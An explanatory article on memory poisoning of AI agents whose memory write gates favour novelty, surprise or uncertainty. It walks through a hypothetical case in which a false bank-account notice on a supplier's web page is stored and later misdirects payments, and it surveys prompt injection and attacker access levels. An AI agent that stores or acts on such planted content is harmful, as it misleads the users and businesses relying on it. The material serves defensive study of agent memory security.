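# Memory systems that favour novelty as a way to plant false content in AI agents

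## How AI agents store and reuse memories

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to read and produce text, to pursue a goal through actions such as searching the web, opening documents or sending email. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and that text is lost when a session ends. Developers therefore add persistent memory, which stores information from one session for use in later ones. This can greatly improve performance. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a benchmark of interdependent multi-session tasks on which agents with active memory completed over 80% of tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents that relied on a long context window alone.

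An agent can't usefully keep everything, so its memory system needs a write policy, which is the rule, formula or prompt that determines what the agent stores, changes or discards. Many write policies select for importance. Others favour novelty (how unlike the stored memories an input is), surprise (how far an input departs from what a model predicted) or uncertainty (how unsure the system is about an answer, or about the value of a memory). This is sensible because an agent gains little from storing a fact it already holds. But an outsider who controls a web page, a document or a message may be able to get false content stored by making it look new. Causing an agent to store false or malicious content that affects its later behaviour is called memory poisoning. Researchers have run most published poisoning attacks on systems that select for importance, so the evidence that attackers can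 exploit novelty rules comes partly from measurements and partly from inference about how the rules work.

### From a web page to a candidate memory

For example, a small company might use an AI agent as an office assistant. In March, an employee asks it to look up a supplier's delivery times, and it opens the supplier's web page. Beside the delivery times, an intruder has added a false notice saying that the supplier has changed banks and listing the intruder's account as the new one.

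Assistants that remember office work are already ordinary products. According to Microsoft, when Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory feature is on, it automatically saves key information from chats and uses it as context for later responses until the user deletes it.

Once the assistant has read the page, the false claim is in its context window along with the employee's request. A system with selective memory extracts candidate facts from this text, filters them and rewrites them, rather than storing all of it. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a design of this kind that several attack studies have since targeted. For each new pair of messages, Mem0 assembles a prompt from that pair, a running summary of the conversation and recent messages (ten in the paper's tests). A language model then extracts the facts that seem worth keeping. In the example, the candidate fact might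 be one sentence saying that the supplier takes payment into the new account.

The sentence an agent saves to memory after reading a web page might not mention the page. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a summariser authorised to write to memory can still turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact.

### Embeddings and the write gate

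To compare the candidate with existing memories, the system needs a measure of likeness. Most use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

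The top line of the formula multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. The bottom line divides this sum by the lengths of the arrows, so that only direction counts. The value runs from 1 for arrows pointing the same way, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have far more entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, and many novelty measures start from such a distance.

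Cosine similarity reflects shared subject matter and doesn't show whether two sentences agree. Two sentences that give different account numbers for the same supplier would normally have a high similarity score, even though they contradict each other.

The write gate is the part of the write policy that admits or rejects one candidate. Mem0 fetches the stored memories most similar to the candidate (again ten, in the tests) and gives them to a language model, which can add the candidate, update an existing memory with it, delete a memory that it contradicts, or leave the store unchanged. In the example, if the store already holds the supplier's true account, a model following the deletion rule could remove the true entry because the false one contradicts it. *MemReader* (2026) proposes a gate in which a model first judges whether the information is complete and has long-term value, and then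 stores it, searches older memories, holds it in a buffer or ignores it. As described, neither design checks whether the claim is true.

Systems also differ in which component decides what to save. In some, the assistant's own model calls a memory tool when it finds something worth saving. In others, a separate manager monitors the conversation and writes the memories. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements in *Hidden in Memory* and noted that a separate manager may run after the exchange has finished, when the system has already taken in the hostile content.

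### Retrieval in a later session

In April another employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The system embeds the request, ranks the stored memories by similarity to it and places the top few in the context window. Zang, Wang and colleagues note in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) that ranking may also depend on keyword overlap, recency or importance scores. A memory that ranks too low never reaches the model. The wording of a request often gives little indication of what the agent needs. Du gives the example of a user who asks why something crashed, when the useful record is a log from two sessions earlier that may share few words with the question.

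A memory that reaches the model may still have no effect, because the assistant might use the account number printed on the invoice instead of the stored one.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that traces poisoned information through an agent's memory, put the whole cycle into two lines:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here Mₜ is the state of the memory after session t, and τₜ is the trajectory of that session, meaning the request, the agent's actions, everything it observed and its final response. U stands for all the extracting, gating and merging that turns the old memory into the new one. In the second line xₜ is the user's request, ρ is the retrieval mechanism and cₜ is what it returns. Retrieval reads Mₜ₋₁, the memory left by the previous session. If the assistant opens the altered page in session 5, the false account can enter M₅, and session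 6 is the first that can fetch it. (Some systems write in the middle of a session; the notation folds this into U.)

The two lines form a loop because what the agent fetches shapes its actions, which become part of the next trajectory. Du concludes that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

### Document stores, text memories and network weights

Selective memory grew out of an older technique, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches passages from a collection of documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. In the classical form, somebody loads the documents and the system leaves them unchanged. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, contrast this with agent memory, which keeps adding material from the agent's own actions and surroundings. They add that the boundary has blurred, because the two share much of their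 machinery and some researchers classify the same program both ways.

Retrieval corruption means planting content so that a system fetches it instead of, or alongside, sound content. It can succeed against a passive store as soon as the document is in the collection, because the store keeps the attacker's exact words. With selective memory, those words must first survive extraction, the gate and rewriting. Success against a document store is therefore weak evidence of how any write policy would handle the same attack.

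The form in which an agent stores its memories also matters, mostly for removing false content. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) uses the term "nonparametric memory" for anything kept outside the model's parameters, such as text, graphs and databases.

Hu and colleagues distinguish token-level memory, which is readable, from parametric memory, which is stored in the network's weights and used only as the model computes. An administrator who doubts a supplier's bank details can find and delete the sentence in a text store, but the weights contain no such sentence. Lin and colleagues describe a system that records each update in a matrix of numbers, where correcting one fact requires evidence of which updates produced it.

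### Prompt injection and what persistence adds

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working for someone else. The attack works because the user's request and the fetched material arrive as text in the same context window, and nothing firmly separates instructions from data. In one test, instructions hidden from the user on a web page changed the behaviour of the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. They also foresaw that an injection copied into memory could outlast the session.

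Injection and memory poisoning overlap but are not the same. An attacker may hide an instruction telling the agent to save something, as Pulipaka and colleagues did in their attack. The supplier's page could instead contain only a false statement, which the assistant stores because it looks like useful business information. Zang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a documentation page falsely names an attacker's server as the official source for a software package.

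A false memory can cause repeated harm once an agent stores it. Yang and colleagues imagine an email that falsely says a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window. The attacker does not have to be present for these leaks, and a filter that inspects one session at a time never checks the planted claim and a later leak together. Lin and colleagues add that poisoned content can spread between agents that share a store.

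Companies have already tried to plant marketing content in the memories of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found businesses hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicks the button, the assistant receives an instruction to remember the business as a trusted source. Microsoft counted over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures cover attempts and don't show how often an assistant stored the instruction.

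### What the attacker can reach

Published attacks assume very different degrees of access to an agent's memory. Those that assume the most access let the attacker write to the store directly. *AgentPoison* (2024) is in this group, since its attack starts with poisoned records already in the agent's memory or knowledge base. These attacks bypass extraction and the write gate, so their results tell us about retrieval and use but cannot show whether a write policy would have let the content through.

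An attacker with less access can only talk to the agent. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who behaves like a regular user and leads the agent to write the harmful records itself. The attack requires a memory bank that all users share, so that one person's records turn up in another's session. The modelled agents also decide whether to keep a record based on user feedback, which here comes from the attacker. A contractor who falsely tells an office assistant that a supplier has changed banks would be this kind of attacker.

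The intruder on the supplier's web site has the least access and controls only outside content. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, the attacker cannot see the model's weights, its system prompt, the write policy or the stored memories, and takes no part in the later conversation. Zang and colleagues let their attacker know the general subject of future requests but not their wording. Such an attacker can still practise on a private copy of a common memory system. This level of access matters most for novelty rules, because the attacker has to get content past the novelty check while guessing what the store already contains.

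### Three success rates

An attack from outside has to succeed at three steps, storage, retrieval and use, and each step has its own rate. The injection success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent stores the planted content. The retrieval success rate is the share in which the system later fetches that content, and the attack success rate is the share in which the content changes the agent's behaviour. If each rate counts only the attempts that passed the previous step, multiplying the three gives the share of all attempts that succeed.

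Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant stores the false account in 0.9 of attempts, fetches it for 0.5 of the payment requests that follow, and acts on it in 0.6 of the cases where it was fetched. Then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27

Out of 1,000 attempts, 900 place the false claim in memory, 450 lead to the agent retrieving it, and 270 end in a misdirected payment. If a stricter gate stored the claim only 10% of the time, the overall success rate would fall from 27% to 3%. An attacker who already gets past the gate 90% of the time has little to gain by improving that rate, since even perfect storage would raise overall success only to 30%.

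The product, 0.27, applies to a single payment request, but a stored memory can affect several. If the assistant handles five payments to the supplier and each has an independent 0.3 chance (0.5 × 0.6) of being misdirected, the chance of at least one misdirected payment is 0.9 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or about 0.75. Independence is a generous assumption, because similar requests tend to fetch the same memories and get similar treatment. The gap between 0.27 and 0.75 still illustrates why Yang and colleagues report both the share of later tasks affected and the share of runs affected at least once.

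Published success rates should be compared carefully because papers name their measures differently. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) uses "attack success rate" for storage alone and "retrieval success rate" for influence on later behaviour.

| Work | Stored | Fetched | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | injection rate | retrieval rate | adversarial usage rate |
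| Yang and colleagues | insertion success rate | retrieval success rate | task-level behavioural reach |
| Zang and colleagues | write success rate | retrieval success rate | attack utilization rate |
| *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* | attack success rate | no separate rate | retrieval success rate |

Studies also use different denominators for their success rates. Yang and colleagues measure behavioural reach over all later tasks, whether or not the system stored or fetched anything, so multiplying it by the earlier rates would count failures to store or fetch twice. Pulipaka and colleagues test retrieval and use separately from injection, partly because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stored only 15 of the planted memories aimed at agent actions, too few to study what happened next. The choice of denominator can change the result considerably. Lin and colleagues list an attack called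 InjecMEM as succeeding in 76.6% of cases where the system fetched the planted memory and 35.6% of cases overall.

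## How memory systems measure novelty, surprise and uncertainty

A write gate that favours new information needs to measure how new that information is. Measures of novelty, surprise and uncertainty can score the same sentence differently.

Importance scores instead estimate how much a piece of information matters, whether or not the agent already holds it. A user's nut allergy is novel only the first time it comes up, but it is just as important the tenth time. In *What Deserves Memory*, Ma, Nan and colleagues (2025) cite Generative Agents, a 2023 system by Park and colleagues, as an example of importance scoring, and object that such scores reflect the designer's intuition and can introduce bias.

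### Novelty as distance from stored memories

The simplest novelty formula finds the stored memory most similar to the candidate and subtracts that similarity from 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, use it in a write gate called A-MAC:

N(m) = 1 − max cos(φ(m), φ(m′))

Here m is the candidate, φ(m) is its embedding, and the maximum runs over every stored memory m′. If the office assistant holds three memories whose similarities to a candidate are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the candidate's novelty is 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. The two less similar memories don't affect it.

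The useful range of this formula depends on the embedding model. *D-MEM* (Song and Xin, 2026) reports that many modern models give even unrelated texts a similarity above 0.7, which would keep most novelty scores below 0.3. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) describes the same problem with a model that embeds both images and text. Unrelated pairs had a similarity of about 0.72, and a new image scored only 0.39 for novelty. After Mouchon rescaled the scores against the typical similarity of unrelated items, new concepts scored about 1.0 and known ones about 0.14.

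D-MEM, the memory system that Song and Xin built, makes a similar correction. It tracks how similar recent inputs were to their closest stored memories, and scores each new input against that record:

S = sigmoid((μ − s) / σ)

In this formula, s is the input's highest similarity to any stored memory, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of recent values of s, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An input whose similarity equals the recent mean scores 0.5. If the recent mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05, an input with a similarity of 0.65 is two standard deviations below the mean and scores 0.88. Song and Xin call this score surprise, although it measures only distance from stored memories and involves no prediction.

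Looking only at the closest memory ignores how many others lie nearby. Wang, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that a candidate in a crowded region is less novel than one near a single isolated memory. Their gate therefore averages over the whole store:

s(c) = (1/κ) · log[(1/N) · Σ exp(κ · cos(c, mᵢ))]

ν(c) = (1 − s(c)) / 2

Here c is the candidate, m₁ to m_N are the N stored memories, and ν is the novelty score. κ controls how much more a close memory counts than a distant one, and SAGE recalculates it from how tightly the stored memories cluster. With κ = 10 and ten stored memories, ν is about 0.21 if one memory has a similarity of 0.8 to the candidate and the other nine have a similarity of 0. If five have a similarity of 0.8 and five have 0, ν falls to about 0.13. The simpler formula gives 0.2 in both cases.

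Because all these scores rely on cosine similarity, a sentence that contradicts a stored memory will usually look familiar to them.

### Surprise as a failed prediction

Surprise needs a model that assigns probabilities to what might come next. The standard measure is surprisal:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model assigned to the input x before x arrived. Surprisal is measured in bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

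Nous, a memory system that Singh (2026) built for *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, works this way. For each attribute of a person or thing, such as a supplier's bank account, Nous stores a list of possible values with a probability for each. A new value receives a small starting probability. If Nous gives 0.99 to the supplier's true account and 0.01 to the account in the false notice, another mention of the true account carries about 0.01 bits of information, while the false notice carries 6.6 bits.

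Nous then updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule. If it assumes that an observation is right 99% of the time, the true account's new weight is 0.99 × 0.01 and the false account's is 0.01 × 0.99. These are equal, so one notice moves the belief from 99–1 to 50–50. (Singh's fuller version also takes account of how reliable each source is.)

Bayesian surprise measures the size of this shift instead of the improbability of the input. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after and before:

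D = Σ q(v) · log₂(q(v) / p(v))

The sum runs over the possible values v, where p is the old probability of each value and q is the new one. For the false notice, the sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01), or about 2.3 bits. If a second notice repeats the claim, its surprisal is only 1 bit and its Bayesian surprise is about 0.9 bits, but it raises the probability of the false account from 0.5 to 0.99.

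Surprisal and Bayesian surprise differ when an input is improbable but doesn't change the observer's beliefs. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair learns nothing about it from another toss, so the Bayesian surprise is zero, even though each toss carries 1 bit of surprisal.

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions from research on the brain and sorts them by what they measure: a mismatch between prediction and observation, the probability that the environment has changed, a mismatch corrected for confidence, or the size of the change in belief. Two systems described as "surprise-based" may therefore respond to different things, although the paper also proves that some definitions are indistinguishable under certain conditions.

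### Uncertainty as entropy

Surprise belongs to a particular input, while uncertainty describes the state of the system's beliefs. The usual measure is entropy, the average surprisal that the system should expect:

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

In the supplier example, entropy is about 0.08 bits before the false notice, when Nous is nearly sure of the true account. It rises to 1 bit after the first notice and returns to 0.08 bits after the second, when Nous is nearly sure of the false one. A system with low entropy is confident but may be wrong.

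Most language-model agents don't keep explicit lists of probabilities, so designers estimate entropy from the model's answers. In *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the model has the current memory in its context window and answers a fixed question about how far the task has got and what information is missing. The system then averages the entropy of the model's predictions for each token, or piece of text, in the answer. A clear memory should produce a confident answer, which has low average entropy.

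### Combining novelty with other factors

A-MAC treats novelty as one of five factors in a weighted sum:

S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T

U is utility, which a language model rates in a single call. C is confidence, N is the novelty score defined above, and R is recency, which halves about every 69 hours. T is a score for the type of content, high for stable information such as preferences and low for passing states. Every factor runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights and the admission threshold by searching for the combination that best matched labelled examples. The best threshold was 0.55.

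The confidence factor measures how closely the candidate's wording follows something in the conversation. It can catch a detail the language model made up while extracting the memory, but not a false statement already in the conversation.

Because A-MAC adds its weighted factor scores, a strong score on one factor can make up for a weak score on another. Suppose all five weights were 0.2, and a candidate scored 0.8 for utility, 0.9 for confidence, 1.0 for recency, 0.7 for type and only 0.1 for novelty. Its total would be 0.70, enough for admission. Raising its novelty to 0.9 would add 0.16 to the total. Once a candidate passes, A-MAC searches for a stored memory with similarity above 0.85 but different content. If there is one and the candidate has the higher total, A-MAC replaces the stored memory with a merged version of the two.

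*Learning What to Retain* (2026) uses a simpler score in a memory for teams of agents. The score weighs a new record's relevance to the task against its overlap with stored records, using a single learned coefficient. The system converts the score into a probability of storing the record, so a higher score makes storage more likely but doesn't guarantee it. When the memory is empty, the score depends only on relevance.

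Song and Xin rejected a weighted sum for D-MEM because a very unusual remark could then get through with almost no usefulness. They multiply instead:

RPE = min(1, U × (S + β)) if U ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The name stands for reward prediction error, a term from research on dopamine. U is again a utility rating from a language model, which must rate passing remarks zero. S is the novelty score, τ is the minimum utility, and β is a constant, 0.4 in the paper's example, that lets useful but familiar inputs through. D-MEM skips an input if the result is below 0.3. If the result is at least 0.3, it stores the input as a new memory, and if the result is at least 0.7, it also links the new memory to older ones and revises those older memories.

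With these settings, and provided that utility clears the minimum, the formula gives the following results:

| Utility | Novelty 0 | Novelty 0.5 | Novelty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08: skip | 0.18: skip | 0.28: skip |
| 0.5 | 0.20: skip | 0.45: store | 0.70: store and revise |
| 0.8 | 0.32: store | 0.72: store and revise | 1.00: store and revise |

A completely familiar input can score at most 0.4, so D-MEM may store it but will never revise older memories because of it. Even a completely novel input needs a utility of about 0.21 to be stored and 0.5 to trigger revision. In Song and Xin's tests, the skipped inputs clustered at low utility, whatever their novelty. Utility therefore mostly determines whether D-MEM skips an input, while novelty has more influence on how deeply an input changes the memory.

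Song and Xin intend contradictions and major changes of preference to trigger revision. However, the formula measures similarity, so a contradiction about a familiar subject may score low. It might still reach 0.7 if the language model rates its utility highly, but it would also need some novelty.

### Sorting by novelty alone

SAGE scores each candidate memory for novelty and compares the score with a threshold. It stores candidates that score clearly above the threshold and ignores those that score below it. If the score is no more than 0.025 above the threshold, a language model merges the candidate with an existing memory. The threshold falls as memories fill a region more densely, because new candidates there tend to be close to something already stored and would otherwise rarely be added.

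Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE may drop a distinct fact because its embedding resembles a stored one, or store the same fact twice because two phrasings of it have dissimilar embeddings. In the supplier example, the gate could discard a genuine change of bank details as redundant if the embeddings of the old and new sentences were close enough. The gate also never deletes a memory.

### Storing what a prediction missed

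Ma and colleagues' system, Nemori, measures surprise by comparing texts instead of calculating a probability. It collects messages, 20 at a time in the main experiments, and a language model divides them into episodes. For each episode, the model writes a narrative and a short cue, such as a note that an employee checked a supplier's details. If the episode continues an earlier one, Nemori merges the two.

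Nemori then fetches related facts from memory and prompts the model to predict what happened, using only the cue and those facts. The model compares its prediction with the original messages and extracts whatever the prediction missed or got wrong. If the memory already holds the supplier's delivery times, the prediction may include them, in which case there is nothing to add. A new bank account would normally be missing from the prediction, so the model would extract it.

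In the last step, Nemori adds each extracted fact, merges it with existing facts, or, when the model judges that it invalidates older facts, deletes those and stores the new one. Unlike a measure based on embeddings, this method can detect a changed number in an otherwise familiar sentence.

Nemori uses prediction error to filter only the facts it extracts. It also keeps the narrative and original messages of every episode, and can fetch both when answering questions. A fully predictable conversation would add no facts, but Nemori would still store its narrative and messages.

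### Surprise in a network's weights

Some designs have no list of memories to add to. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a family of models in which a small neural network serves as the memory and changes its weights as it reads. For each piece of input the network tries to produce a value from a key, and the squared error is its loss, ℓ. The surprise is the gradient of that loss, which shows how the weights would have to change to reduce the error. The update has two parts:

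Sₜ = ηₜ · Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ · ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) · Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

M stands for the memory's weights and x for the input. The term with θ adds the surprise of the current input. The term with η carries over some surprise from earlier inputs, so the memory also records what follows a surprising input. The number α sets how much old content the memory forgets at each step.

Suppose a memory has a single weight of 2, with a key of 1, θ = 0.1, and no carry-over or forgetting. If the correct value is 2.1, the gradient is −0.2 and the weight moves to 2.02. If the correct value is 5, the gradient is −6 and the weight moves to 2.6, a change thirty times as large. Surprising inputs change the memory more, but any input can change it because no gate admits or rejects inputs.

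This memory is used to process very long inputs, and Behrouz and colleagues report that it scales to contexts of more than 2 million tokens. Their paper uses "persistent memory" to mean fixed weights that hold knowledge about a task, not information that an agent carries from one session to the next.

*EVAF* (Han, 2026) uses a gate to update a small set of parameters added to a language model when a passage has both high surprise and high emotional valence. Surprise is the model's average surprisal over the passage. The probability of a write is the product of two sigmoid functions, one for each signal, so a very low value on either makes a write very unlikely. In Han's tests, the gate typically opened on 3 to 8 of 210 conversational turns.

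### Robot memories and event boundaries

Robots record far more than they can keep, and much of it is repetitive. *AURA* (2026) describes a robot controller that reads its memory at every step but writes to it only when a learned gate opens. One input to the gate is the memory's error in predicting the current camera frame. Training penalises the gate for opening on more than 15% of steps, but it can still open more often when a task requires it.

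*Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot memory system that stores short video clips when Bayesian surprise spikes. The system estimates how far each new frame shifts its expectations. It does this using a trained video model's more abstract description of the frames, because the raw pixels of leaves moving in the wind would remain hard to predict however often the robot saw them. It saves eight frames around each spike, which on average produced 1.28 clips per minute and kept 1.7% of all frames.

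The EM-LLM system, as Gorlo and colleagues describe it, uses the surprisal of individual tokens to split a language model's context into events of different lengths. A surprising token starts a new event, but tokens do not have to be surprising to be stored, so EM-LLM is not an example of a write gate that favours novelty.

### Agents that write more when unsure

Uncertainty seems to be the least common reason for an agent to store something. The clearest example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and keeps past steps in a buffer for further training. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores every step once, and stores a step a second time if the program was unusually uncertain about its action and the action earned a reward. Later training is more likely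 to use the duplicated steps.

One method counts only uncertainty that more experience could reduce, and leaves out uncertainty that comes from chance. Its results were mixed. On the game Seaquest it scored 28.3 on average, compared with 19.9 for the better of two rival methods, but on Freeway it scored 51.1 against 56.7. The games were simple, and the stored items were actions and rewards, not statements that could be true or false.

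Language-model agents tend to favour low entropy, meaning low uncertainty. *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that discards a new description if its entropy is above 1.4, and later deletes memories that remain uncertain and carry little weight. Nous also deletes beliefs whose entropy exceeds a limit. In *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, choosing the lowest-entropy attempt out of five improved accuracy without any training.

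Other designs record uncertainty without treating it as a reason to write more. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores several rival conclusions from an observation, each with a probability, and gives the agent all of them at retrieval. This is meant to prevent an agent from acting on a single stored conclusion, never returning to the alternatives and becoming more confident in a mistake. *Beyond Heuristics* (2025) proposes that estimates of value and uncertainty should guide memory operations in general. A gate built on that proposal could either favour or exclude uncertain inputs.

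### Savings in tokens and storage

The main reason to measure novelty with a formula is that it takes less computation than calling a language model. In A-MAC, the novelty calculation took 32 milliseconds per candidate memory, while the language model's utility rating took 2,580 milliseconds. Using the formula to filter out repetition first avoids many calls to the model.

D-MEM has the largest reported reduction in token use, at over 80%. Song and Xin compared it with A-MEM, which puts every input through the full process of linking and revision. D-MEM used 319,000 tokens, compared with 1,648,000 for A-MEM, and its answers were slightly more accurate. However, the test conversations were 75% synthetic noise, such as small talk and random remarks, which favours any system that skips inputs.

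The gate also didn't filter out the noise very well. It skipped 53.9% of the real turns and only 43.2% of the synthetic ones, so the saving came from skipping many turns of both kinds. D-MEM limits the damage by keeping skipped text in a separate buffer, which it searches when the main memory has no good match. On the conversations without added noise, D-MEM scored 21.6 on questions about single facts, while A-MEM scored 44.7. Song and Xin attribute the gap to short factual statements that the gate had skipped.

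SAGE saves less, but the evidence is more convincing because Wang and colleagues tested it on ordinary benchmark conversations. With GPT-4o-mini, SAGE made 2,297 calls while building its memory and cost $0.36, compared with 3,217 calls and $1.24 for Mem0. Another language model graded its answers slightly lower, at 52.2 compared with 53.5. Ma and colleagues loaded Nemori's extracted facts into two other memory systems. The facts took up 45% to 64% less space than raw messages, and average accuracy stayed within 4% of the original.

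### Evidence that the signals select useful memories

Any system can save space by discarding memories, so the harder test is whether selecting for novelty and surprise keeps the ones the agent will need. Zhang and colleagues compared A-MAC's decisions with labels showing which memories should have been admitted. They used F1, which combines precision (the share of admitted memories that belonged in the store) with recall (the share of memories belonging in the store that the gate admitted). F1 does not directly measure the quality of the agent's answers.

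A-MAC reached an F1 of 0.583, with a precision of 0.417 and a recall of 0.972. It admitted almost every memory it should have, but it also admitted a larger number that it should have rejected. Removing content type lowered F1 the most, to 0.476. Removing novelty had the second-largest effect, lowering F1 to 0.555, a drop about a quarter as large. In a separate validation test, even the loosest threshold, which rejected no useful memories, gave an F1 of 0.529.

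These results call for some caution. Besides the F1 of 0.583, Zhang and colleagues report 0.482 for personal conversations and 0.338 for professional ones, which together contain the same number of test cases. The F1 for a whole set must lie between the values for its two parts, so 0.583 can't come from the same decisions. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Ma and colleagues made a more direct comparison by having a language model extract either facts from each episode in the usual way or only what a prediction had missed. They then answered questions using only the extracted facts. The prediction-based facts scored 65.0, compared with 52.0 for the usual method, with GPT-4o-mini, and 74.9 compared with 65.5 with GPT-4.1-mini. The advantage may come partly from the different prompts, since comparing two texts could lead a model to read the episode more carefully.

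The robot experiment by Gorlo and colleagues has a better control, because the alternatives stored the same amount of video. Without clips, the robot's question-answering system was right 71.1% of the time. Clips taken at random or at regular intervals raised this to 76.1%, and clips chosen by surprise raised it to 79.6%, so more than half of the gain came from having any clips at all. Mouchon found no such advantage in an image classifier. Storing only surprising examples halved the memory used, but retention was 84.2%, compared with 83.7% when the system stored everything, and a difference that small doesn't mean much in single runs.

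Scores from different papers are hard to compare. D-MEM, Nemori and SAGE all report results on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, but they don't all use the same grading method. Singh graded one set of answers twice and got 32.5 for strict word overlap and 60.0 from a lenient language model. Labels for question types also vary between papers. A score of about 44.7 for A-MEM appears under single-fact questions in Song and Xin's paper and under open-domain questions in Singh's.

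### Research prototypes and products

A-MAC, D-MEM, SAGE and Nous are research prototypes tested on benchmark conversations, and the robot systems are at a similar stage. Titans comes from Google Research, but the models in the paper had at most 760 million parameters, which is small for a language model. Han tested EVAF on models of up to 7 billion. Researchers at the business-software company Workday developed A-MAC, but they don't report that Workday's products use it. Nemori is the closest to practical use, since Ma and colleagues have released code they describe as production-grade.

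None of these papers reports a novelty gate in a widely used product, and it is unclear whether any such product has one. Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier memory system of SAGE's type with an explicit novelty gate. Mem0, which is available as a commercial service, has a less formal equivalent, in which a language model can leave the memory unchanged when a candidate adds nothing new. The model bases this choice on the text instead of a numerical threshold, so an attack that exploits one of the formulas above might not work against it.

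## Surprise and salience in human memory

Some designers of novelty rules draw on research about the brain. Gorlo and colleagues based their robot's memory on evidence that people update their memories when their predictions fail, and Song and Xin named D-MEM's central score after a dopamine signal. Psychologists have studied surprise and memory for almost a century. They have also studied false memories, and most of the well-known ways of planting one in a person don't involve surprise.

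### The isolation effect

People recall an item better when it differs from the items around it. This is called the isolation effect, or the von Restorff effect, after Hedwig von Restorff, who published the classic experiments in 1933. *Zeigarnik and von Restorff* (MacLeod, 2020) describes them. In the first, people studied lists of eight pairs. Four pairs were of one kind, such as nonsense syllables, and the other four were each of a different kind, such as numbers or colours. People later recalled 79% of the unique pairs and 44% of the others. In a later experiment, with one unique item in a list of ten, recall was 70% for the unique item and 22% for the others.

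Von Restorff thought that people remembered the odd item better mostly because the similar items interfered with one another and were remembered poorly. In the list of ten, she put the odd item near the start, where it had little chance to look unusual and so make a stronger impression, and people still recalled it well. If she was right, the advantage arises partly when a person searches memory, because there is little to confuse the odd item with.

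MacLeod concludes that storage and retrieval both contribute. Elhalal, Davelaar and Usher (2014), in *The role of the frontal cortex in memory*, found a pattern consistent with an effect at storage. Among 47 students, an odd word had a larger advantage late in a list, after several similar words. But each student saw only two lists for each position, and the results were noisy.

The von Restorff effect is very reliable in recall but has rarely appeared in recognition tests, where people judge whether they have seen an item before. In *The Von Restorff Effect in Free Recall, Recognition, and Source Memory*, Kamp, Lenhof and colleagues (2025) found no recognition advantage in three experiments unless people took a recall test first. In three more experiments, they collected more observations per person and controlled the order of testing, and the effect appeared in both recognition and memory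 for an item's source.

### Novelty and the dopamine loop

In *The Hippocampal-VTA Loop*, Lisman and Grace (2005) proposed an influential account of how the brain selects new information. They described a circuit that connects the hippocampus, which is vital for remembering events, with the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a group of midbrain cells that release dopamine.

The loop begins when parts of the hippocampus use a familiar cue to recall what usually comes next. They send this prediction to a region called CA1, which also receives information from the senses. Lisman and Grace suggest that CA1 compares the two and produces a novelty signal when they don't match, although they say the exact location of the comparison is uncertain. The signal passes through three relay areas, the last of which normally inhibits the dopamine cells in the VTA. Novelty reduces this inhibition, so the VTA releases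 dopamine into the hippocampus. There it enhances long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons that probably underlies long-term memory. Without dopamine, the strengthening fades within about an hour.

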